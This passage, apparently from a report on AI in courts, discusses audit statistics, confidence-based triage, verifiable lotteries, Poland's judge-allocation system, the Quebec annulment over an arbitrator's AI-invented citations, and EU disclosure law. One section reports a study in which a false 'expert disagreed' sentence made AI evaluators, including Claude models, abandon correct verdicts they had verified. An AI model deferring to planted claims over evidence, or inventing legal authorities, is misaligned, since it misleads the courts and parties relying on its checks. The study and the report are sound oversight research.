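A court can find out whether its reviewers are missing defects by auditing their work. It draws a random sample of finished decisions, gives the files to someone with enough time to check them fully, and counts the errors. If 4% of the Los Angeles debt claims should have failed, a sample of 300 would contain about 12 such claims. Auditors as good as the unaided law students would find about nine. Checking the sample at the students' pace would take 71 hours, about 1% of the time needed to check a whole year's requests.

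An audit corrects only the sampled decisions and estimates how much error remains in the rest. In England, where judges must verify every AI output, an audit could only supplement the judges' own checks.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor finds no errors in *n* randomly chosen cases. The true error rate, *p*, may still be above zero. The chance that one case is sound is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

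(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small error rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A sample of 300 cases with no errors supports the claim that the error rate is below 1%, and 3,000 cases with no errors support a limit of 0.1%. In a court with 30,000 cases a year, those limits still allow for up to 300 and 30 wrong decisions, respectively. If the auditor finds even one error in 300 cases, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%.

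The rule assumes that the auditor never misses an error. An auditor who finds only 80% of errors will find one in a given case with probability 0.8*p*, so the bound becomes

*p* ≈ 3/(0.8*n*)

If auditors catch 80% of errors, a sample of 300 clean cases, meaning cases in which they found no error, supports an error rate below 1.25% instead of below 1%. The court would need 375 clean cases to support "below 1%". If auditors catch only a fifth of errors, 300 clean cases support only "below 5%". Auditors who catch no errors will report a clean sample every time. If the Los Angeles staff had audited one another's work at their normal pace, they would probably have learned nothing. A court can estimate its auditors' detection rate by planting known errors in the sample.

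### Which cases to audit, and how often

A purely random sample consists mostly of easy files. A court can sample risky files more heavily if it corrects for this when it estimates the overall error rate. Suppose that 2,000 of the 30,000 debt claims concern debts that have changed hands several times. The court audits 150 of these and finds 15 errors, then audits 150 of the other 28,000 and finds three. The error rate is 10% in the risky group and 2% in the other, which implies about 760 errors in the whole caseload, or 2.5%. Pooling the two samples without the correction would give a misleading rate of 6%. The court still has to sample ordinary files, because whoever defined the risky group may have overlooked a risk.

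Each audit applies only to the version of the tool that produced the sampled decisions. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) reports that many American jurisdictions require certification of voting software, yet officials have often used updated, uncertified versions because they wanted new features or repairs. A court could first run each new version of its tool on files that auditors have already checked, and examine every answer that changed. It should keep those files from the supplier, who could otherwise tune the product to them. The court should then have a new random sample audited, since the new version may fail on files unlike the old ones.

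Audits are poor at detecting rare but grave errors. If a tool leads a court to jail the wrong person once in 10,000 cases, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including such a case. To support a claim that the error rate is below one in 10,000, an audit would need to review about 30,000 cases and find no errors. A court should therefore keep checking every case in which an error could deprive someone of their liberty or their children, and use audits in those cases to measure how well the checkers do.

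### Letting the system flag doubtful cases

Some courts may prefer triage, in which the software's confidence rating for each draft determines how closely staff review it. They review low-confidence drafts in full and give the rest a light check or none.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and the system flags 200 as doubtful. If the system's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, the flagged drafts might contain 40 of the 50 errors. Reviewers who find 90% of those will correct 36 and leave 14 in the caseload. If the system's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the flagged drafts will contain only about 10 errors. With the same time and care, the reviewers will then correct about nine errors and leave about 41.

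A tool can report high confidence even when it makes the most serious errors. In the invented debt case, a tool that never retrieved the defendant's letter on page 48 could do so because it would have a sworn statement, a matching date and a precedent, and no evidence to the contrary. Sending every file that contains a letter from the defendant to a person would be safer, although software would still have to recognise the letter.

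To test triage, the court has to audit drafts the system did not flag. A sample of 300 from the 800 unflagged drafts would contain about four errors if the system's confidence predicts errors well, and about 15 if it does not predict them at all. Auditing only the flagged drafts would mislead the court, because they would contain fewer errors when triage was failing.

### A second AI as the checker

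A court with more drafts than its staff can check might have a second AI model check the first model's work. This helps only with errors that the two models do not share. Two products from different suppliers may use the same underlying model. Also, if text-recognition software misreads a date in a scanned bank statement, both models will work from the wrong date. The checker should therefore start from the original documents, although it can still be influenced by what people tell it about the answer.

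*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI evaluators that judged whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as repairing software or moving a database. The evaluators could inspect the evidence themselves by opening files, running code and querying the database. Each evaluator assessed each task three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the assessment with one added sentence stating that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

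That false sentence overturned up to 40% of an evaluator's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the type of task. In one case, an evaluator confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived and then failed the agent anyway. In most of their harmful reversals, the two Claude models tested investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert. They also tended to reverse themselves more often after longer investigations, so telling them to look harder might not help. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about a tenth of correct verdicts.

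The best remedy was a one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews. For one model, it reduced harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. But the expert's note sometimes corrected a wrong verdict, and the instruction also reduced the share of wrong verdicts corrected from 30% to 12%. Requiring the evaluator to cite specific evidence for each requirement reduced harmful reversals only from 18% to 16%. This is disappointing for courts, which often rely on citations to keep AI output tied to the evidence.

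The experiment did not involve lawsuits, and newer models may behave differently. But court files often contain similar notes. Brown and colleagues give labels from an earlier triage as a typical example, and a clerk's approval or the draft's own conclusion could have the same effect. A safer method is to give the second model the file and the legal question without the draft, then have a person examine every disagreement between the two answers. Both models may be wrong even when they agree, so the court should also audit a random sample of those cases.

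### Proving that a program followed its rules

Another approach is to prove that a program applied the rules it was supposed to. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity, meaning that an authority announces its rules and applies them consistently. They argue that publishing a program's code does not prove this, because people can still wonder whether the authority used that code in their case.

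One tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The owner of a file, such as a program or a list of names, uses a computer to calculate a short code from the file and then publishes the code. Nobody can work out the file's contents from the code, but if the owner later reveals the file and a matching key, anyone can confirm that it is the same file.

Another tool is a random seed, a recorded starting number from which a program calculates all its random choices. The same seed always produces the same choices, so anyone with the program, the inputs and the seed can repeat a draw.

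Kroll and colleagues apply these tools to the lottery through which the United States awards 50,000 residence visas a year. In the 2012 lottery, the State Department initially announced incorrect results because of programming errors. The program also took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun it. The redesigned lottery would work roughly like this:

1. Long before the draw, the State Department publishes a commitment to its program. It also publishes a random number of its own.
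2. Once it has the applications, it publishes a commitment to them, which fixes the entries without revealing anyone's name.
3. Officials draw more random numbers at a public ceremony. The department combines these with its own number and with data identifying each application to produce the seed.
4. The program uses the seed to put the applicants from each region in random order, and takes the required number from the top of each list.
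5. The department publishes the results with a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical proof that the sealed program, applied to the sealed applications, produces those results, and it reveals neither the program nor the applications.
6. If someone challenges the lottery, a court can order the department to open the commitments. The court can then compare the program with the statute and rerun the draw.

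An official who wanted a friend to win could not secretly change the program, the entries or the seed after the department had fixed them. But it is hard to prove that the department did not add invented applicants at the start and save their places for its favourites. The department could also refuse to open a commitment, which would reveal that it had broken the rules but not what it was hiding.

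### Poland's lottery for judges

Since January 2018, the Polish Ministry of Justice has run a similar lottery to assign cases to judges in the ordinary courts. The program, called SLPS, is meant to stop anyone from steering a case to a friendly judge. Critics soon questioned whether its draws were random, partly because the media reported that it had repeatedly assigned the same judge to politically sensitive trials of one person.

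In December 2018, an administrative court in Warsaw rejected a request for the source code of SLPS, the random case allocation system. According to Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm*, the court considered the code technical and subject to copyright, and thought specialist bodies should scrutinise it rather than citizens. One of the bodies it had in mind, the Supreme Audit Office, did examine SLPS. DELab UW's *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as public information* quotes the office's conclusion that the project had not achieved random and even allocation by the end of the audit.

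In 2021, Poland's Supreme Administrative Court ruled that a step-by-step description of the algorithm that randomly assigns cases to judges is public information. The Ministry of Justice then published 46 pages, according to Moje Państwo Foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021). Jan Żankowski, an engineer at the foundation, found the description understandable but not enough to justify full trust, because the ministry could run a modified program or repeat a draw until it got the judge it wanted. He asked for the list of judges and the other inputs, and for a public source of randomness, such as that day's national lottery numbers. The method for the visa lottery would fix both the inputs and the randomness before the draw.

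In Gazeta Prawna's *Czarna skrzynka losuje sędziów*, the creator of an outside project called Monitor SLPS describes trying to audit SLPS from its results, using nearly 10 million draw reports obtained from the ministry. He could not establish whether any single draw was fair, because the reports do not show what happens inside the program and its operators can change judges' workload figures. But the reports did reveal faults. For more than a year, the program ran some draws between pairs of judges incorrectly, choosing only from the first four positions in a pool that could contain ten. India's draft regulations would leave less room for such outside checks, since they require yearly audits but keep them in-house, according to DSCI's *Brief on Draft Regulations for Use of AI in Courts, 2026* (2026).

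The ministry has since made the assignment of judges less random by handing part of it to people, whose choices nobody can rerun. In October 2025, the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, repeated a claim by IT specialists that one person in the ministry had been able to decide which judge got which case. 300Polityka's *Żurek* (2025) reports that the program would still draw the reporting judge, but the head of each court's department would choose the other two members of a panel under a set procedure.

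The dispute has also reached the EU's Court of Justice. After a judge moved to another division, a Warsaw court reassigned 100 of that judge's cases by lot among 17 judges. Aneta Łazarska received 56, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sprawa sędzi Anety Łazarskiej i sądowego totolotka pod lupą Trybunału Sprawiedliwości UE*. With equal odds, she would have expected about six. SLPS takes workload into account, so the odds may not have been equal, but Łazarska could not check whether that explained the result. She asked the Court of Justice whether a judge assigned in this way counts as an independent tribunal established by law.

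In a non-binding opinion in March 2026, Advocate General Dean Spielmann, who advises the Court, accepted random allocation if safeguards prevent interference. Rzeczpospolita reports that he considered the published algorithm and draw reports transparent enough without the source code. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz*, however, the opinion does not directly answer the question of secrecy. The Court had not yet ruled when EU Law Radar described the case.

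Spielmann objected to rules that let a court take cases away from a judge without criteria or reasons. A mathematical proof that the program had chosen the new judge correctly would not solve this problem, because it could not show that the court was right to remove the previous judge.

### Fixed rules and open standards

Proofs of procedure suit lotteries because someone can write out the whole rule in advance. They would also suit the four-year limit in debt cases, where a court could commit to the program and the dates, then prove that the program had compared them correctly. It could not do this for "reasonable costs" or "the best interests of the child", because no complete rule exists for either.

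Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that computers favour hard rules over the standards and balancing tests common in law. They add that when software learns its rule from data, nobody can verify the rule directly in the way they propose. People must first specify a property the system should have, such as giving the same result if the applicant's gender changes, and then design the system so that others can verify that property.

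A court could still commit to a particular language model, its instructions, the case file and a seed. If the software were fully repeatable, the court could later prove which version had written a draft and that nobody had altered the instructions. This would help with suppliers' unannounced updates, but the proof would be just as valid if the draft had ignored the defendant's letter.

Rules can be applied consistently and still be unfair. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replies to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in wider social processes rather than in the code. For example, a risk score can apply the same weights to every defendant but rely on arrest records from a city where the police stop some groups more often. A court can look for such effects by comparing results across many cases.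 Kroll and colleagues consider such outside testing the weakest way to understand a system, because a tester who sees a pattern often cannot tell what caused it. The Polish draw reports support both positions, since they exposed a fault but could not show whether anyone had interfered with a particular draw.

### An acceptable average and one person's case

The main objection to replacing case-by-case checks with audits is that people have a right to a proper decision in their own case, and an acceptable average across cases does not show that anyone checked theirs. If a court audits 300 of 30,000 files, the other 99% are not reviewed.

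A low average error rate can also hide a high risk for some people. Suppose 2% of the files contain a handwritten defence, and the tool gets half of those wrong but makes no other mistakes. Its overall error rate is 1%, which a court might accept, but each defendant with a handwritten defence has a 50% chance of a wrong decision.

A Polish case shows how little general transparency can offer an individual. A defendant asked for the SLPS data behind the choice of the judge in his criminal appeal, including the judges' workloads and the pool for the draw. In *II SAB/Lu 183/25* (2026), the Wojewódzki Sąd Administracyjny w Lublinie, a regional administrative court, agreed that such data are in principle public information. But it dismissed his complaint because he wanted them for his own case, and the law on public information exists to serve the public interest. The court told him to look for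 the draw report in the case file, but even if he found it there, it would not have let him verify the draw.

Defenders of audits can reply that human courts do not prove that each case was decided properly either. A signed judgment identifies who is responsible, but does not show whether that person read the whole file. Human reviewers checked the claims against the Los Angeles defendants and still approved some they should have rejected. If the court had used a more accurate tool and audited it seriously, more of those defendants might have received the right decision.

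The argument for auditing the system is a good answer to anyone who demands proof that a person checked each case. It does not remove the right to have a person consider the case, because people can have a right even when they would struggle to prove a breach of it. The argument is most convincing for undefended claims that depend entirely on documents, where the human check may already be nominal and the defendant has submitted nothing to consider. It is much weaker once a defendant has filed a defence.

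A court could therefore rely on audits for many undefended claims and have a person read every file in which the defendant has responded. Few debt defendants respond in Los Angeles, so a person would have few of those files to read there.

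## Checks by the parties and by appeal courts

A defendant who has responded to a claim can also check the ruling herself. In the invented debt case, the woman who wrote the letter on page 48 would notice at once that the judgment leaves it out. To get the error corrected, she has to receive the court's reasons, compare them with the file, have the means to object and reach a court that can change the result. Knowing that the court used AI also helps her, because she can then guess which mistakes to look for.

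If each of these five conditions held in 80% of the cases where the previous one held, parties would get only about a third of errors corrected (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

### How the parties in Quebec found out

In April 2026 a Montreal judge, Martin Sheehan, annulled an arbitrator's decision because the arbitrator appeared to have delegated it to AI. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), no earlier annulment over AI-generated reasoning had become public.

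The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) arose from a claim by Centre de Santé Osman, which provides residential care for adults. The centre sought about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for a period when it had beds available but received no payment. Its agreement required a written notice of disagreement within 90 days, but the association representing it sent one almost three years after the authority's refusal. Under the agreement, such disputes went to an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whom the two sides chose from a list of ten. In August 2025 he dismissed the claim as too late.

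According to Gluckstein's *An Algorithm Is Not an Arbitrator*, lawyers for Osman and the association repeatedly failed to trace the arbitrator's sources. The arbitrator's own reasoning relied on one article and four rulings. Sookman's *AI ethics court overturns arbitration decision* (2026) reproduces Sheehan's findings that the article could not be found and that none of the four rulings existed. Three of the rulings had reference numbers that belonged to unrelated cases.

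The health authority argued that the court should not conclude without expert evidence that the arbitrator had used AI. Sheehan replied that civil cases require proof only on the balance of probabilities. Since every legal authority behind the arbitrator's reasoning was false, Sheehan inferred that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to review the result.

The inference is reasonable, but Sheehan could draw it only because the mistakes were obvious. If an arbitrator had signed a machine-written decision unread and its citations were genuine, the parties would have had no evidence of it. False citations or quotations also alerted litigants in the South African and American rulings. As models invent fewer citations and quotations, parties will find it harder to learn that a judge relied on AI, even if judges check no more carefully than before.

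### Whether judges should disclose their use of AI

Parties would not need to look for signs of AI use if judges disclosed it, but the rules on disclosure differ widely. English judges generally do not have to mention using AI for research, whereas the CEPEJ guidelines and India's draft regulations call for disclosure. Under the 2024 version of UNESCO's guidelines, judges should mark the passages that AI wrote, for example with quotation marks.

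Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that publish text to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose when AI generated it. This may include judgments. But the duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Most courts could claim this exception for a signed judgment, and the Act does not specify how thorough the review must be.

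The best argument for disclosure is that it helps the parties decide what to check first. A party who knows that AI summarised the exhibits can start by checking whether the judgment overlooks one. Disclosure may also make judges more careful, since a judge who has to describe a check has a reason to carry it out.

Opponents of a duty to disclose AI use can point out that judges don't disclose which paragraphs a clerk drafted. AI is also built into ordinary search engines, so a broad duty would put the same uninformative notice on almost every judgment. Losing parties might also appeal because AI was used rather than because of any error. In Brazil and Mexico, where judges must give fuller reasons than European law demands, disagreement with the reasoning alone has led to frequent appeals.

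The comparison with clerks is fair when AI finds a case that the judge then reads. It is weaker when the judge relies on an AI summary instead of reading the documents, because the parties would want to know that the judge had relied on a summary, whoever wrote it. Requiring judges to disclose only that kind of use and any AI drafting of the reasons would give parties most of the benefit of disclosure without a notice for every search.

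### What the reasons reveal

The right to a fair trial, under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, requires judges in Europe to give reasons for their decisions. They need not answer every argument, but they must address those that could decide the case. The debtor's letter could decide the case, so a judge who ignored it would probably breach this duty. However, the duty is largely formal, so a judge can satisfy it with reasons that are wrong.

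Reasons allow the losing party to see whether the court considered its case and to decide whether to appeal. Writing them also tests the judge's own view. The Quebec Superior Court cites an appeal court's earlier observation that people often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it.

A judge who has a language model write the reasons skips that test. The model can produce a plausible justification for either result, so fluent reasons are no longer good evidence that anyone thought the case through. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes how predictive AI could recommend a result, generative AI could write reasons for it, and an overworked official could rubber-stamp them. The party can still check such reasons against the law and the file, but will find it harder to tell whether the judge did.

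One proposal would extend the duty to cover judges' use of AI. Judges would have to state which tool and version they used, at what stage they used it, what they copied from it, whether it changed their first view of the case, and how they checked its output. They would also have to explain in general terms how the tool works.

The explanation of the tool would probably help least. Few judges could write one, and the debtor doesn't need it to see that her letter is missing. Judges also may not know whether the AI changed their view. The account of how the judge checked the output is more useful, because a party can test it. If a judge states that she compared the summary with all 55 pages, the debtor can ask why page 48 is not in it. But writing each statement takes up some of the time that AI saves.

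### The European right to an explanation

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people the right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Most judgments already contain the main elements, so in court Article 86 would add the explanation of the system's role.

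The right to an explanation under Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the starting date for every provision that was not already in force or postponed, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) does not postpone Article 86, but it delays until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify court tools as high-risk. Before then, a litigant formally has this right, but the court can plausibly reply that no system yet counts as high-risk. Systems already in use by that date and intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

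Even after these dates, the right will have gaps. A supplier may classify its tool as preparatory, and a judge may say that the decision was not based on the tool's output. A party who does not know that the court used AI will not ask for an explanation.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, contains an older right to information about automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment. The Court held that handing over the algorithm is not enough, and that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to explain how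 far different data would have changed the result. This is easy for a simple risk score. For example, removing a pending charge lowered the invented shoplifter's score from 5 to 3.

A company that invokes trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see. National law may not deny access in every case that involves a trade secret. Under such a rule, someone independent could have examined the COMPAS formula in the Loomis case.

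The ruling has limited reach in courtrooms, however, because this right mainly concerns decisions made solely by automated means. In the earlier *SCHUFA* case, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can be such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract, as Mondaq's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* explains. A litigant could argue by analogy that a risk score is also such a decision if a judge drew strongly on it. But both cases concerned contracts, and a separate EU directive governs most use of personal data in criminal justice.

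This right does not cover decisions that a human has meaningfully reviewed, so a party who suspected that the judge had signed an AI draft without reading it would have to prove it. Article 86 avoids this problem because it also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a system's output.

### What an appeal court would need to see

To reconstruct how a ruling came about, an appeal court would need the judge's prompts, the documents the judge gave the tool, the tool's version, its original output and the later edits. It would also need a record of what was checked against which source. The list of documents would show, for example, whether the tool received a particular page. The edits would be harder to interpret, since a judge who checked a draft may leave it unchanged because it is right.

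Courts would also have to keep these records for longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs. In Quebec, more than eight months passed between the arbitrator's decision and Sheehan's judgment.

The greater difficulty is that judges and arbitrators deliberate in secret. Quebec's Court of Appeal has held that arbitrators may not discuss a case with outsiders once they have begun to deliberate, so that the decision reflects only their own opinion. Sheehan adds that a decision-maker who enters confidential information into an AI tool may breach this secrecy.

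The records could show whether the decision was the judge's own, which is what the secrecy is meant to protect. But they could also expose a judge's passing doubts. A conscientious judge might ask for a draft in favour of each side to see which holds up. If the parties could read both, the loser would quote the abandoned draft on appeal, and judges might stop testing their views this way.

Courts could tell the parties which tool and version the judge used and which documents the tool received, but seal the rest of the record, including the prompts and drafts. If a party found a concrete sign of a problem, such as an invented case or an ignored document, a different judge could open the sealed part and decide what to disclose, much as the Court of Justice requires for trade secrets. A cryptographic commitment could prove that nobody had later altered the record. But a judgment with no visible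 error would never trigger an inspection, even if the judge had signed it without reading it.

### What a higher court can correct

The parties in Quebec could not appeal. A court there may annul an arbitrator's decision only on a few grounds, which do not include mistakes of law. Osman and the association argued that the 90-day limit was unlawful, but Sheehan rejected this argument, partly because the Court of Appeal had once upheld a contractual 120-day notice requirement. The arbitrator's result may therefore have been correct, and a real precedent would have supported it.

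Sheehan annulled the decision because the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure. The parties had chosen the arbitrator personally, so they were entitled to have him decide. Clerks and research assistants may help if the arbitrator remains responsible for the drafting. Sheehan did not rule out AI as a drafting aid, and accepted that a decision might stand if the arbitrator used AI minimally or on a less important issue.

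The passages that Sookman reproduces also leave open whether an appeal court would uphold a decision that contained no error, despite the same procedural defect. If it did, delegation to AI would invalidate a decision whose merits no court may review but not one that a court can review in full. That contrast is odd but has some logic, because an appeal court can supply the reasoning that the lower court's decision lacked. The High Court of Andhra Pradesh did something similar when it upheld an order that cited four invented cases.

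Courts elsewhere may demand more proof than Sheehan did. Many countries follow the New York Convention, a treaty on enforcing arbitrators' decisions, or a United Nations model law. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, courts applying the treaty generally require a substantial defect or a link between the defect and the result. Some require the objecting party to prove that the outcome would have been different. Sheehan required only that the failure had probably had a significant effect on the result. A party that cannot see the prompts or drafts will struggle to prove even that, unless the errors are as obvious as they were in Quebec.

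Appeals can also leave errors uncorrected. In Quebec, an appeal court corrects mistakes of fact only if they are manifest and decisive, so a subtle misreading of one document could survive an appeal. Appeal judges can also miss obvious errors, as in the Mumbai insolvency case, where an appeal tribunal repeated the false authorities.

### Letting the parties check before the decision

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has used an AI arbitrator in documents-only construction cases since November 2025. The AI summarizes the parties' submissions, and the parties check the summary before the AI drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft and issues the decision. *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (AAA, 2025) describes the parties as the first level of human oversight.

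In a newer description, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties also review an AI analysis that identifies the key issues in the case.

This check comes when errors are easiest to correct. Parties often feel that a judge or arbitrator did not properly understand their arguments (Mayer Brown, 2025), and here they can object before the misunderstanding affects the result. The debtor would see that the summary omitted her letter and could have it added without an appeal.

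However, the parties do not see the AI's draft decision, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (October 2025). They can correct the summary of their arguments, but only the human arbitrator checks how the AI gets from those arguments to a result. The arbitrator receives a finished draft, the format in which reviewers seem most likely to miss errors. The AAA reports that early tests were 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper, but neither figure measures how many faulty drafts the arbitrators corrected. That number matters more now because the AAA plans to extend the system to other types of dispute later in 2026, as Dechert reported in April.

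The objection that succeeded in Quebec would probably fail against this system, because both parties must agree to use it, which makes an AI draft part of the procedure they chose. But they also chose a human review, so an arbitrator who signed the draft without reading it would still break the agreement.

Courts cannot rely on consent in the same way, since defendants do not choose to be sued. According to a lecture published by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026), machines should not decide cases autonomously without the parties' fully informed consent. Courts could still borrow the AAA's summary check, which requires only that both sides take part. A judge who planned to rely on an AI summary could first give both sides a week to correct it.

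### When nobody is there to object

In Los Angeles, the 94% of debt defendants who do not respond would not correct a summary, ask for an explanation or compare the judgment with the file. The company that won has no reason to point out an error in its own favour. The parties in Quebec had lawyers and about C$1.2 million at stake, but a defendant who owes $6,480 could easily spend more than that on an appeal.

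People who respond without a lawyer can do part of the checking, and they often know the facts better than anyone else in the case. The debtor in the invented example knows when she stopped paying, but she may not know that the sentence quoted from *Harlow* continues with "unless the debtor disputes it". In the Quebec case, someone without legal training could have typed three of the reference numbers into a legal database and found unrelated cases. The fourth ruling took more work to check, and Sheehan relied on a legal publisher's confirmation that it did not exist. It would be harder still to recognise that a real case doesn't support the point it is cited for.

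Courts could make judgments easier to check by linking each finding to a page of the file and each authority to its full text. Tools like the Default Assistant already produce the quotes and page numbers. A court could send them to the defendant in plain language, with a one-page form for objections and a few weeks to return it before the claimant company may collect.

Some people who ignored the original claim might respond to a list of specific statements about their own payments. Others will never see the list, because it will go to the last address the company had for them. In their cases, only court staff or an auditor can find the error.
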